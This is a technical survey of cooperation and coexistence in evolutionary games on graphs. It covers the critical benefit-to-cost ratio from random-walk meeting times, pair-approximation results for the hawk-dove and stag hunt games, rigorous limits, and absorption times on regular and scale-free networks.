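Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation in the donation game can succeed on a large graph where everyone has k neighbours if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, is greater than k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found this rule by pair approximation. The random-walk method of Allen and colleagues gives an exact condition for any connected graph.

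Here, selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator at a random vertex takes over with a probability above 1/n, the chance of a neutral mutant. A cooperator can meet this standard with only a small advantage. With 100 players, four neighbours each, b = 10, c = 1 and selection strength w = 0.001, its chance of taking over rises from 1 per cent to about 1.07 per cent.

### From payoffs to a critical ratio

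Suppose players average their payoffs over their neighbours and have fitness 1 + w × payoff. At w = 0, a random player dies and a random neighbour's strategy fills the place. Player i has weight π_i, its degree divided by the sum of all degrees, and the weighted share of cooperators is the sum of their weights. Across an edge between a cooperator and a defector of degree a, the cooperator's strategy replaces the defector's with probability 1/(na). This adds a weight proportional to a, so the expected gain is the same for every a. It equals the expected loss from the defector's strategy replacing the cooperator's, so the weighted share is a martingale, meaning its expected value never changes. The share must end at 0 or 1, so a single cooperator starting at vertex i takes over with probability π_i, which averages 1/n over all vertices.

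When w is small but positive, payoffs make this share drift. A cooperator competes for a vacancy with the other neighbours of the player who died, and these rivals are two steps away from it. To first order in w, the expected change per step is

(w/n) · Σ π_i · (payoff of i − average payoff at the end of a two-step random walk from i)

where the sum runs over the cooperators. A cooperator pays c and receives b in proportion to the share of cooperators among its neighbours. Its rival pays c only if it also cooperates, and the rival's neighbours are three steps from the first cooperator. We therefore need to know how often players one, two and three steps apart hold the same strategy. Because the drift already contains the factor w, we can take these frequencies from the neutral process.

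In the neutral process, every strategy is a copy of a neighbour's earlier one, so tracing a player's strategy back in time gives a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. The walks from two players i and j merge when they meet, which makes them coalescing random walks. Let τ_ij be the expected number of moves before they meet, where each move is a step by one of the two walks, picked at random.

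Players i and j hold different strategies only if their lines have not yet met and one of the lines leads back to the first cooperator's vertex. If the lines have not met, the probability that one of them leads there is 2/n. Each step of the contest moves one of the walkers with probability 2/n, so the walkers stay apart for n · τ_ij/2 steps on average. Multiplying this by 2/n gives τ_ij, so τ_ij is also the expected number of steps during which i and j hold different strategies.

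The meeting times solve a system of linear equations, with τ_ii = 0 and, for i ≠ j,

τ_ij = 1 + ½ · Σ p_il · τ_lj + ½ · Σ p_jl · τ_il

Both sums run over all players l, and p_il is 1/deg(i) if l is a neighbour of i and 0 otherwise. A population of 100 gives 4,950 such equations, one for each pair of players, whereas first-step analysis would need about 2^100.

Now start a random walk at vertex i with probability π_i, and let t1, t2 and t3 be the average meeting times between its two ends after one, two and three steps. Adding up the drift over the whole contest gives the cooperator's fixation probability:

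1/n + (w/2n) · [b · (t3 − t1) − c · t2]

If t3 exceeds t1, selection favours cooperation when b/c is above the critical ratio

(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1)

### Four players in a line

Number the players 1 to 4 from left to right. The line looks the same from both ends, which leaves four unknowns:

τ12 = 1 + τ13/4

τ23 = 1 + τ13/2

τ14 = 1 + τ13

τ13 = 1 + τ12/4 + τ14/4 + τ23/2

The solution is τ13 = 32/7, τ12 = 15/7, τ23 = 23/7 and τ14 = 39/7. Each end player has weight 1/6 and each middle player has weight 2/6, so t1 = 53/21, t2 = 32/21 and t3 = 61/21. The critical ratio is t2/(t3 − t1) = 32/(61 − 53) = 4. Allen and colleagues found that the line is the only one of the six connected four-player graphs on which selection can favour cooperation.

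### When everyone has k neighbours

If two walkers stand at the ends of a random walk and one of them moves, they stand at the ends of a walk that is one step longer. The average meeting time therefore falls by 1 with each added step, except when the walk had already returned to its start. In that case the walkers were together, and we have to add the time they take to meet again. This re-meeting time averages n when all degrees are equal. A walk is at its start after zero steps, cannot be there after one, and is there after two with probability 1/k. This gives the values that Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, list for such graphs:

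t1 = n − 1, t2 = n − 2, t3 = n + n/k − 3

The critical ratio is therefore

(b/c)* = (n − 2) / (n/k − 2)

and it tends to k as n grows. In effect, a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than its rival has, and the benefit from that neighbour must cover the cost of helping all k.

Allen and colleagues infer that the re-meeting time is n at every vertex. This is true on symmetric graphs, but *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, 2026) gives a counterexample, the Frucht graph, which has no symmetry although its 12 vertices all have degree 3. The critical ratio is still correct because it depends only on the average re-meeting time.

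Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, had already proved the rule b/c > k. When b/c exceeds k, selection favours cooperation on every sufficiently large connected graph where all players have k neighbours. The exact threshold does not depend on the number of initial cooperators, if we place them at random and compare their chance of taking over the population with their initial share.

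The next table gives the ratio for 100 players. The last column is an approximation for G(n,p) with the same mean degree.

| Neighbours k | Connection probability p | Critical ratio, everyone has k neighbours | Critical ratio, G(n,p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 73.5 | 76 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 196 | 208 |
| 50 or more | 0.51 or more | none | none |

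At k = 50 the ratio is infinite, and above that it is negative. When players are joined to more than half the population, a cooperator's rivals receive at least as much help as it does. On the complete graph the ratio is −99, so selection favours spite, where a player gives up c to do others more than 99c of harm.

### The effect of connection probability

The approximation for G(n,p) comes from Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models*. They replace every vertex's re-meeting time with a common value and obtain

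(b/c)* ≈ [p(n² − 3n + 4) − 2] / [(n − 2)(1 − 2p)]

The sign changes at p = 1/2, which corresponds to k = n/2 when all degrees are equal. Their formulas for the fixation probability have b and c swapped, but the critical ratios are correct.

Fotouhi and colleagues compared this approximation with exact solutions for many random graphs, but their G(n,p) graphs all had p of at least 0.2. On sparser graphs the approximation is probably somewhat too low. Cooperation does best where a cooperator's neighbours have few other neighbours and so interact mostly with the cooperator. The approximation leaves out the fact that random walkers starting in such places meet again sooner, which gives these places less influence on the ratio. A graph of 100 players with a mean degree of 4 also usually has one or two isolated players, so the ratio applies only to the largest component.

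Allen and colleagues computed exact critical ratios for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 players from ten models, including G(n,p). Selection could favour cooperation on 71 per cent of them, and the critical ratio was always above the mean degree. The ratio varied considerably among graphs with the same mean degree. Even some six-player graphs with identical lists of degrees have different critical ratios.

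A large random graph G(n,p) is connected only if its mean degree is above about log n, so cooperation on a connected graph needs a benefit of at least about log n times the cost, or 14 times for a million players. If everyone has exactly three neighbours, a benefit just above three times the cost is enough. If p stays fixed as the population grows, the required benefit grows in proportion to n. At p = 0.1, it rises from 12 times the cost with 100 players to 125 times with 1,000.

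Meng and Masuda found on a range of networks that removing a single edge usually lowers the ratio and adding one tends to raise it. They also give a faster, approximate way to find the best edge to remove, but it works much less well for choosing an edge to add.

Cooperation also needs a smaller benefit when players keep all their neighbours but interact more with one of them. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) studies graphs where every player has the same total edge weight, and summarises the effect of structure as an "effective degree". Suppose each player in a large population has ten neighbours but plays half of its games with one of them and also copies that neighbour most readily. The effective degree is then 3.6, so the benefit must exceed 3.6 times the cost instead of ten times. Strong ties can make cooperation possible even if everyone interacts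 with everyone. In a population of 100 divided into fixed pairs, partners must interact more than 12 times as often as any other two players.

### Why birth-death updating does not help

Under birth-death, a player's offspring displaces a direct neighbour, so a cooperator's rivals are one step away instead of two. These are the players it helps. If all degrees are equal, the condition for selection to favour cooperation becomes

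b · (t2 − t1) > c · t1

Since t2 − t1 = −1 and t1 = n − 1, the critical ratio is −(n − 1) for every k, so a sparse graph helps cooperation no more than a complete one does. Pairwise comparison doesn't favour cooperation on these graphs either, according to *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*.

### Different graphs for playing and copying

The rule b/c > hg/l, given earlier for players with h partners and g role models of whom l are both, is an approximation for large populations. The random-walk method gives an exact condition for any pair of graphs if the replacement graph is connected. Let t(a,m) be the average meeting time between the ends of a walk that takes a steps on the replacement graph and then m steps on the interaction graph. The critical ratio is

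(b/c)* = t(2,0) / [t(2,1) − t(0,1)]

Suppose everyone plays with everyone but copies only k neighbours. The average meeting time from a player to its own partners differs from the average to a rival's partners only because the rival does not play with itself. The denominator is therefore −t(2,0)/(n − 1) and the ratio is −(n − 1). The ratio is the same if players have k partners but can copy anyone. Complete mixing in either activity removes any help that the other graph could give cooperation.

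In the simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, players interacted only with direct neighbours while their set of role models grew step by step. Cooperation fell at first, as the formula would suggest. In public goods games, where a group shares the benefits, it then partly recovered or stopped falling under death-birth and imitation updating. Cooperation did not recover in the prisoner's dilemma, so the recovery may depend on playing in groups.

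*Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) uses the two-graph formula for the imitation rule, where a player's own strategy competes with its neighbours'. The replacement graph then has a loop from each player to itself, but the interaction graph does not. Chen's exact result for equal degrees can be written as

(b/c)* = [n(k + 2) − 2(k + 1)] / [n − 2(k + 1)]

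For large n, the threshold is k + 2. With 100 players, it is 6.6 at k = 4 and 15.1 at k = 10, so cooperation is harder to establish when players hold on to their own strategies.

Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They also add loops, but the threshold for large n falls to (k + 2)/2 if a loop counts as much as an edge to a neighbour. It falls because their players also play the game with themselves, so cooperators get back part of the benefit they provide. With 100 players and k = 60, selection otherwise cannot favour cooperation, but it can if loops have a weight above about 0.21. This result applies where a cooperator shares in its own contribution, and does not show that stubbornness promotes cooperation.

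### Other games and the structure coefficient

The same calculation covers every symmetric two-strategy game. Let ρ_A be the chance that a single A-player takes over a population of B-players, and ρ_B the chance of the reverse. Under weak selection, ρ_A exceeds ρ_B when

σ · u(A,A) + u(A,B) > u(B,A) + σ · u(B,B)

The structure coefficient σ depends on the graph and the update rule but not on the payoffs. It measures how much more weight a strategy's payoff against itself has than its payoff against the other strategy. Substituting the donation game's payoffs gives b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), so we can find σ from the critical ratio:

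σ = [(b/c)* + 1] / [(b/c)* − 1]

*Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (Richter, 2018) gives the structure coefficient for a population of n individuals, each with k neighbours, as [(k + 1)n − 4k] / [(k − 1)n]. This is close to (k + 1)/(k − 1) in a large population. The coefficient equals 1 when k = n/2 and (n − 2)/n on the complete graph.

For the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 2 and 1, stag has the higher fixation probability when 4σ > 2 + σ, or σ > 2/3. With 100 players, every k meets this condition. In Miękisz's version, where stag pays 5 or 0 and hare always pays 3, the condition is σ > 3/2. In the hawk-dove game, hawk has the higher fixation probability when σ < 4/3.

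| Neighbours k (n = 100) | σ | Running stag hunt | Miękisz's stag hunt | Hawk-dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.61 | stag | stag | dove |
| 6 | 1.35 | stag | hare | dove |
| 10 | 1.18 | stag | hare | hawk |
| 99 | 0.98 | stag | hare | hawk |

With four neighbours or fewer, death-birth updating therefore favours the better but riskier convention in Miękisz's game, whereas best response with rare errors led to hare. The better convention's advantage is hard to obtain on G(n,p), because σ > 3/2 requires a critical ratio below 5 and hence a mean degree below 5. A graph that sparse is usually disconnected when it has more than about 150 players.

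A strategy can have a higher fixation probability than its rival and still have one below 1/n. In the running game on a complete graph with more than six players, a single stag hunter has slightly less than a 1/n chance of taking over, and a single hare hunter has an even smaller chance. The two standards agree in the donation game, where the gain from switching strategies does not depend on the opponent. For other games, comparing a fixation probability with 1/n requires the meeting times of three random walkers as well as those of two.

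The arrangement of several initial cooperators can also matter. In *Fixation properties of multiple cooperator configurations on regular graphs* (2019), Richter computed σ for different arrangements on graphs of 12 players with three neighbours each. A single cooperator has σ = 1.5 and needs a benefit above five times the cost. For three cooperators on the Frucht graph, σ ranges from 1.40 to 1.69. The best arrangement, a triangle, lowers the required benefit-to-cost ratio to 3.9, while the worst raises it to 6. These differences shrink as the population grows.

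### When payoffs change during the contest

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* examines pairs of players whose game can change from round to round. If the players' actions do not affect these changes, only the average payoffs matter under weak selection. A benefit that is 5 half the time and 15 the other half then has the same effect as a constant benefit of 10.

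The benefit that cooperation needs changes if players' behaviour determines the next game. Suppose the benefit is b1 after both players cooperate and a lower value, b2, after anything else. On one network with hubs, cooperation needed a benefit of 9.92 times the cost when the benefit was fixed, but b1 had to exceed only 6.84 times the cost when b2 was lower than b1 by the cost. In the snowdrift game, an anti-coordination game in which a lone cooperator also receives the benefit, the same kind of change raises the threshold.

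The difference arises because these comparisons hold b1 fixed and lower b2. In the donation game, lowering b2 reduces the payoff of defectors who exploit a cooperator. In the snowdrift game, it also reduces the payoff of the lone cooperator, whose success is essential when cooperation is rare.

On the complete graph, the paper gives the critical value for the donation game as

b1/c = −(n − 1) + [(n + 1)/3] · (b1 − b2)/c

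Adding up the payoff differences over the contest confirms the formula but shows that it gives an upper limit on b1/c, below which selection favours cooperation. With 100 players and b1 − b2 = 4c, b1 must be less than about 36c. In a large population, the condition can hold only if b1 − b2 is more than about 3c.

Changing games can help cooperation under pairwise comparison too. On large graphs where everyone has k neighbours, cooperation has a higher fixation probability than defection when b1 − b2 exceeds 2c, provided that n is much larger than both k and b2. With n = 100 and b2 = 100, b1 − b2 has to be about 4c. The method replaces the changing game with a fixed "effective game", an approximation that agrees closely with simulations.

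### Computing the ratio for a given graph

Solving the equations for all pairs by ordinary elimination takes about n⁶ operations. McAvoy's algorithm reduces this to about n³ · (log n)² in theory and n⁴ in practice. The condition τ_ii = 0 prevents standard routines from solving the system in about n³ operations, so the algorithm first finds the n re-meeting times from a separate system of n + 1 equations, then uses them to recover all the meeting times.

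On a laptop, this took 7 seconds for a G(n,p) graph of 1,000 players with mean degree 40, 94 seconds for 2,000 players and 26 minutes for 4,000. A direct sparse solver took 6 minutes for only 150 players. The running time depends on the number of players but not on the number of edges, and the same meeting times work for every donation game on the graph. At this rate of growth, a million players would take nearly 200,000 years, so large random graphs require the approximate formula or iterative solvers. Allen and colleagues used iterative solvers, which are fastest on sparse graphs.

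### As selection grows stronger

For four players in a line, first-step analysis gives the exact threshold at any selection strength, because a single cooperator can lead to only a few mixed states. With c = 1, the benefit at which a single cooperator's chance of taking over equals 1/4 is 4 in the weak-selection limit, about 4.2 at w = 0.1 and about 5.0 at w = 0.3. A cost of 10 per cent of baseline fitness raises the threshold about 5 per cent above its weak-selection value, and a cost of 30 per cent raises it by about a quarter.

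On other graphs, stronger selection may shift the threshold in the opposite direction. In the simulations of changing games, transitions between games still helped cooperation in the donation game and hindered it in the snowdrift game under strong selection. But on some graphs cooperation could prevail only with the transitions, and on others it failed with or without them.

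## Coexistence on sparse graphs and how long it lasts

A large well-mixed hawk-dove population settles at two thirds hawks. Random copying must eventually eliminate one strategy from a finite population, but this may take so long that an observer would only ever see the mixture. On a sparse graph, the number of neighbours affects both the share of hawks at which the population settles and how long it stays there.

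### Tracking neighbouring pairs

In a well-mixed population, the share of hawks, x, is enough to describe the state. On a graph, copying makes neighbours more likely to play the same strategy, so we also need q(H|H), the chance that a random neighbour of a hawk is a hawk, and q(H|D), the chance that a random neighbour of a dove is a hawk. Calculating exactly how these pairs change would require tracking groups of three players, which depend on groups of four, and so on. Pair approximation avoids this by assuming that the chance of a dove's neighbour being a hawk does not depend on what the dove's other neighbours play, and likewise for hawks.

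Ohtsuki and colleagues do this for death-birth updating when everyone has k neighbours. Under weak selection, payoffs change x slowly, while copying quickly changes which strategies are next to each other. We can therefore hold x fixed and find the arrangement that copying alone produces.

Suppose a hawk fills the place of a dead dove. The new hawk is next to its parent, and each of its other k − 1 neighbours is a hawk with probability q(H|D), so the event creates 1 + (k − 1) · q(H|D) hawk-hawk edges on average. If a dove fills the place of a dead hawk, the parent is a dove, and the event destroys (k − 1) · q(H|H) hawk-hawk edges. Without selection the two events are equally common, so the gains and losses balance when

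q(H|H) − q(H|D) = 1/(k − 1)

Counting hawk-dove edges from either end also gives x · [1 − q(H|H)] = (1 − x) · q(H|D). Together the two equations yield

q(H|H) = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) and q(H|D) = x − x/(k − 1)

When each player has four neighbours and two thirds of players are hawks, 78 per cent of a hawk's neighbours are hawks, compared with 44 per cent of a dove's. Hawks therefore fight each other more often than they would in a well-mixed population.

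### The replicator equation on graphs

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, put these frequencies into the update rule and found that the result is again a replicator equation, but with altered payoffs. The payoffs between players of the same strategy stay as they were. A player of A gains an amount m against B, and a player of B loses m against A. Under death-birth updating,

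m = [(k + 1) · u(A,A) + u(A,B) − u(B,A) − (k + 1) · u(B,B)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

Payoffs between players with the same strategy have more weight because copying makes their meetings more common. As k grows, m approaches zero, leaving the ordinary replicator equation.

For the hawk-dove game, with hawk as A, the correction is m = (1 − 3k)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], and the difference between the altered payoffs is 2 + m − 3x. The population settles where this is zero:

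x* = (2 + m)/3

At k = 4, m is −1.1, so a hawk effectively earns 2.9 against a dove instead of 4, and a dove earns 1.1 against a hawk instead of 0. The equilibrium share of hawks is then 0.30.

We can check this by comparing a hawk and a dove competing for the same vacancy. When 30 per cent of players are hawks, the hawk has earned 4 on average from its three surviving neighbours and 2 from the player who died. The dove has earned 4.8 and 1.2 respectively. Both totals are 6, so neither strategy has an advantage.

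At k = 3, m is −2. Hawks and doves then do equally well against doves, but hawks do worse against hawks than doves do, so the share of hawks falls towards zero, more and more slowly as they become rare. The sparse graph thus eliminates a strategy that would make up two thirds of a well-mixed population. In general, death-birth updating removes hawks when their well-mixed share is at most (k + 1)/[k(k − 1)], which is 0.67 at k = 3, 0.42 at k = 4 and 0.12 at k = 10.

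Ohtsuki and Nowak derive similar corrections for birth-death updating and for the imitation rule in which a player's own strategy competes with those of its neighbors. Pairwise comparison gives the same equation as birth-death. The table shows the equilibrium share of hawks under each rule.

| Neighbours k | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death or pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
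| 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Well-mixed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A sparse graph can also create coexistence. One of Ohtsuki and Nowak's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 8 while the cooperator earns 0. Defectors take over a well-mixed population, but when each player has three neighbours and updating is death-birth, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. The donation game cannot produce such a mixture, because the difference between the two strategies' altered payoffs is the same at every x.

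In the stag hunt, the correction lowers the share of stag hunters needed for stag hunting to spread from one third in a well-mixed population to 0.22 with ten neighbours and 0.04 with five. With three or four neighbours, stag hunting spreads on average from any starting share.

Ohtsuki and Nowak conjecture that the equation also holds on many graphs with unequal degrees if the mean degree replaces k. If so, a G(n,p) graph of a million players, which needs a mean degree of about 14 to be connected, would have 59 per cent hawks, compared with 67 per cent in a well-mixed population. Hawks could disappear only at a much lower mean degree, where the graph is no longer connected and the prediction would apply to its largest component.

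### Why spatial snowdrift games seemed to show the opposite

In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. According to *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, this contradicted a common belief that structure helps cooperators. It also seems to conflict with the death-birth column above, where sparse connection favours doves, the cooperators in the hawk-dove game.

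The two games are the same. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and getting home is worth b to each. Clearing the road costs c, which the drivers share if both shovel. With b = 5 and c = 4, subtracting 1 from every payoff gives our hawk-dove game, in which doves shovel and hawks stay in the car. Subtracting a constant makes no difference under weak selection when all degrees are equal.

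The update rule is the assumption that differs. EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, describes the rule, which is a version of proportional imitation. Players copy only neighbours with higher payoffs, but all the neighbours compete for the player's place at once. Because players compare payoffs with their neighbours, as in pairwise comparison, the rule belongs in the last column of the table, where sparse connection favours hawks. At k = 4, the share of doves falls from 33 to 17 per cent.

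Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, attributes the effect of the rule to the same cause as in the donation game. Under birth-death updating, players compete with the neighbours they play against, so a hawk competes directly with the dove it has exploited.

Birth-death updating can harm cooperation, but Ohtsuki and Nowak find that it raises the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game when b/c is above 3/2, whatever the number of neighbours. In our game b/c is 1.25, which is below that threshold. In the hawk-dove game, birth-death updating favours whichever strategy is more common in the well-mixed equilibrium, while death-birth updating always favours doves.

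The agreement with Hauert and Doebeli is only qualitative, because they did not study weak selection and they placed players on lattices, where a player's neighbours often share other neighbours. But the lattice is unlikely to explain their result, since according to EvoLudo, cooperators do worse on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, whether updating is synchronous or asynchronous.

### What mathematicians have proved

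Pair approximation ignores correlations beyond neighbouring pairs, without proof that their effect is negligible. The rigorous approach starts from the voter model, in which each player copies a random neighbour regardless of payoff. A game under weak selection is a voter model perturbation, meaning a voter model whose copying rates depend slightly on payoffs.

Cox, Durrett and Perkins proved a general theorem about such perturbations on infinite lattices of three or more dimensions. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, applied it to games. If we measure distance in units of 1/√w and time in units of 1/w, then as w tends to zero the local share u of a strategy follows a reaction-diffusion equation:

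∂u/∂t = (σ²/2) · Δu + φ(u)

The first term on the right describes how copying spreads a strategy through space, where σ² measures how far a copy typically travels and Δu measures how the local share differs from the shares nearby. The second term, φ(u), is the replicator equation for an altered game. It takes this form because many rounds of copying pass before payoffs have a noticeable effect, so each neighbourhood is always close to the arrangement that the voter model would produce at the current share. If the altered game has a stable mixed equilibrium, both strategies survive forever on the infinite lattice when selection is weak enough.

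The alterations have the same form as Ohtsuki and Nowak's, but their sizes are calculated from coalescing random walks, as are the critical ratios for cooperation. Two neighbours can hold different strategies in the long run only if the walks that trace their strategies back have some chance of never meeting. In one or two dimensions the walks always meet, so copying alone produces ever larger patches of a single strategy, and the argument fails.

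On a finite lattice, the outcome also depends on the strength of selection, w. Cox and Durrett (2018), in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, consider a lattice whose opposite sides are joined and identify three ranges of w. For a million players in three dimensions, these ranges are separated by w = 0.000001 and w = 0.0001. When w is far above 0.0001, different regions can have different shares of each strategy, as in the reaction-diffusion equation. Between the two values, strategies spread across the whole lattice before selection has much effect, so the overall share follows the replicator equation of the altered game. When w is far below 0.000001, chance determines the outcome and selection has no effect in the limit.

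*The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* (Chen, 2021) proved convergence for a wide class of finite graphs under death-birth updating. For typical graphs in this class, w must be far above 1/n and far below 1. If w is of order 1/n, chance and selection are comparable in strength, so the share of each strategy follows a random path instead of a differential equation. The theorem also requires random walks to spread quickly over the whole graph. They spread too slowly on a two-dimensional lattice for the theorem to show any effect of selection.

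Degrees may vary as long as the largest and smallest stay within a constant factor of the average as n grows, so a random graph whose players have between three and six neighbours can qualify. Chen's result partly confirms Ohtsuki and Nowak's conjecture, since the limit is a replicator equation with modified payoffs. But these changes to the payoffs depend on how random walks behave on the particular graph, and Chen does not show that the mean degree determines them.

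The condition on degrees excludes G(n,p) with a fixed mean degree, where the effect would be largest. In that case, some players in the largest component have only one neighbour, while the highest degree grows without limit as n grows. If the mean degree instead exceeds log n by a fixed percentage, all degrees stay within a constant factor of one another, but they also grow without limit, so the correction to the well-mixed equation vanishes.

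### Where pair approximation fails

On an infinite tree where every vertex has k neighbours, two random walks that start at neighbouring vertices have probability (k − 2)/(k − 1) of never meeting. The same factor appears in q(H|D), so pair approximation gives the exact frequencies of neighbouring pairs on such a tree. When k = 2, the tree is a line, the walks always meet, and calculating the correction m would require dividing by zero.

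The error in pair approximation comes from groups of three, where it slightly overstates the chance that three walks all stay apart. Solving for the three walks on an infinite tree with k = 4 and using the result in Durrett's formula lowers the equilibrium share of hawks from 0.30 to about 0.29. The error is therefore small for random graphs with equal degrees, which look like trees around most players. Chen recovers Ohtsuki and Nowak's explicit equation only for the donation game, which does not involve groups of three.

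Graphs with many short loops are a bigger problem for pair approximation. On a lattice or in a close-knit social network, a player's neighbours influence one another by routes that the approximation leaves out, and Ohtsuki and colleagues expected discrepancies there.

The method can fail completely under strong selection, because payoffs then shape neighbourhoods as fast as copying does. In *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, Evilsizor and Lanchier (2015) studied death-birth updating with fitness equal to payoff. They proved that two strategies can coexist if each player interacts with enough others, and that one strategy takes over for some payoffs at which a well-mixed population would keep both. Their coexistence proof covers only games in which players with the same strategy earn from each other at most about 5 × 10^(−34) times what players with different strategies do. For ordinary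 payoffs, the evidence that both strategies survive comes from simulations.

If players copy their best-paid neighbour, both strategies can persist even in a coordination game. *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Foxall and Lanchier, 2016) gives conditions under which players on an infinite line freeze into a mixture. Miękisz's stag hunt meets them: stag pays 5 against stag and 0 against hare, and hare always pays 3. Suppose a block of stag hunters borders a block of hare hunters. The last stag hunter earns an average of 2.5, and everyone in the hare block earns 3. The last hare hunter stays with hare because its stag-hunting neighbour earns less than 3. The last stag hunter stays with stag because its other neighbour, also a stag hunter, earns 5. In our own stag hunt, however, the paper's conditions imply that stag takes over the line from any positive starting share, if each player's starting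 strategy is chosen independently at random.

### From equilibrium to absorption

A frozen mixture can last forever because its players never copy a neighbour with a lower payoff. When copying involves chance, the mixture eventually ends. The absorption time is the time until a connected population becomes uniform. Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026), in *Absorption and Fixation Times for Evolutionary Processes on Graphs*, distinguish it from the fixation time, which averages only over the runs the mutant wins.

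The mixed equilibrium of a hawk-dove game is metastable, meaning that the population stays near it for a long time but not forever. A strategy disappears only if a run of chance events eliminates it despite selection pushing the population back toward the equilibrium.

We can estimate the waiting time from the average change in x per step and its variance, both of which Ohtsuki and colleagues derive for death-birth updating. For the hawk-dove game with averaged payoffs, twice the average change divided by the variance is

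γ · w · n · (x* − x), where γ = 3(k + 1)(k − 2)/k²

Adding this up from x* to an edge at distance y gives γwny²/2. The absorption time therefore grows roughly like

exp(γ · w · n · y²/2)

where y is the distance from x* to the nearer edge. The rarer strategy is usually the one that disappears.

| Neighbours k | Equilibrium share of hawks | Strategy likely to disappear | Exponent divided by wn |
|---|---|---|---|
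| 3 | 0 | hawk | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | hawk | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.50 | either | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.56 | dove | 0.26 |
| Well-mixed | 0.67 | dove | 0.17 |

In this game, reducing the number of neighbours, k, at first prolongs coexistence because it brings the two strategies closer to equal shares. Below k = 7, hawks become the rarer strategy and further reductions shorten coexistence. At k = 3 there is no mixed equilibrium.

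The exponent contains w and n only as a product. If w stays fixed while the population grows, the absorption time grows exponentially. If w shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the exponent stays the same and the time grows only in proportion to n, as it does without selection. The next table gives approximate mean absorption times for a well-mixed population that starts with half hawks and half doves. One generation is n steps, or one update per player on average.

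| Players n | No selection | w = 1/n | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690 generations | 770 | 1,400 |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | about 450,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | 7,700 | more than a billion |

With 1,000 players, selection of this strength merely doubles the time. With 10,000 players, the mixture is permanent for any practical purpose.

The table also shows why the replicator equation and the weak-selection fixation formulas can describe the same game so differently. The fixation formulas require wn to be small, in which case chance soon eliminates one strategy. The replicator equation requires wn to be large, in which case the population stays near its equilibrium.

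### Degrees that vary widely

Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, calculated how unequal degrees affect the waiting time. On a scale-free network, the share of players with k neighbours falls as k^(−ν), so a few players have very many neighbours. Each step of their model picks a random edge, and if its two players use different strategies, one may replace the other at a rate that depends on fitness.

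They found that the logarithm of the absorption time is proportional to

w · n · μ1μ2/μ3

where μ1, μ2 and μ3 are the averages of the degree, its square and its cube. Well-connected players raise μ3 most, which lowers the result. On a scale-free network, μ3 grows with n when ν is 4 or less, so the absorption time grows more slowly than exponentially in n, though still faster than any power of n. The table leaves out constant factors.

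| Degree exponent ν | Logarithm of the absorption time grows like | Value for n = 1,000,000 and w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | w · n | 10,000 |
| 3.5 | w · n^0.8 | 630 |
| 3 | w · √n · log n | 140 |
| 2.5 | w · n^(1/3) | 1 |

With this strength of selection and ν = 2.5, even a million players may not be enough for lasting coexistence. Simulations with 400 to 4,000 players agreed with the predicted growth for exponents of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Assaf and Mobilia also report the same kind of growth under other update rules.

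Unequal degrees have a mild effect on G(n,p). For Poisson degrees with mean d, μ1μ2/μ3 is (d² + d)/(d² + 3d + 1), which is 0.84 at d = 10, so the absorption time still grows exponentially with n. This estimate covers only the effect of unequal degrees, because Assaf and Mobilia treat the strategies of neighbours as nearly independent. Their equilibrium therefore stays at its well-mixed value however sparse the network is. A full account of a sparse random graph would have to combine their correction with the one from pair approximation.

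### Telling lasting coexistence from slow fixation

A population that is still mixed when a simulation stops may be metastable or just slow to reach fixation. Fixation is often slow even without a mixed equilibrium. For a mutant of constant fitness under birth-death updating, Brewster and colleagues cite upper limits on the absorption time of order n⁶ steps for a neutral mutant and little more than n³ for any other. These limits grow polynomially with n rather than exponentially, but they can still exceed any reasonable time limit for a simulation.

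One test of coexistence is to start the population from very different shares of the two strategies. Suppose 10,000 players with ten neighbours each play the hawk-dove game, with death-birth updating, averaged payoffs and w = 0.01. Runs that start with 20 or 80 per cent hawks should both approach 56 per cent within several hundred generations, then fluctuate around it with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Without selection, the average over many runs would stay at 20 or 80 per cent, while individual runs would drift further apart.

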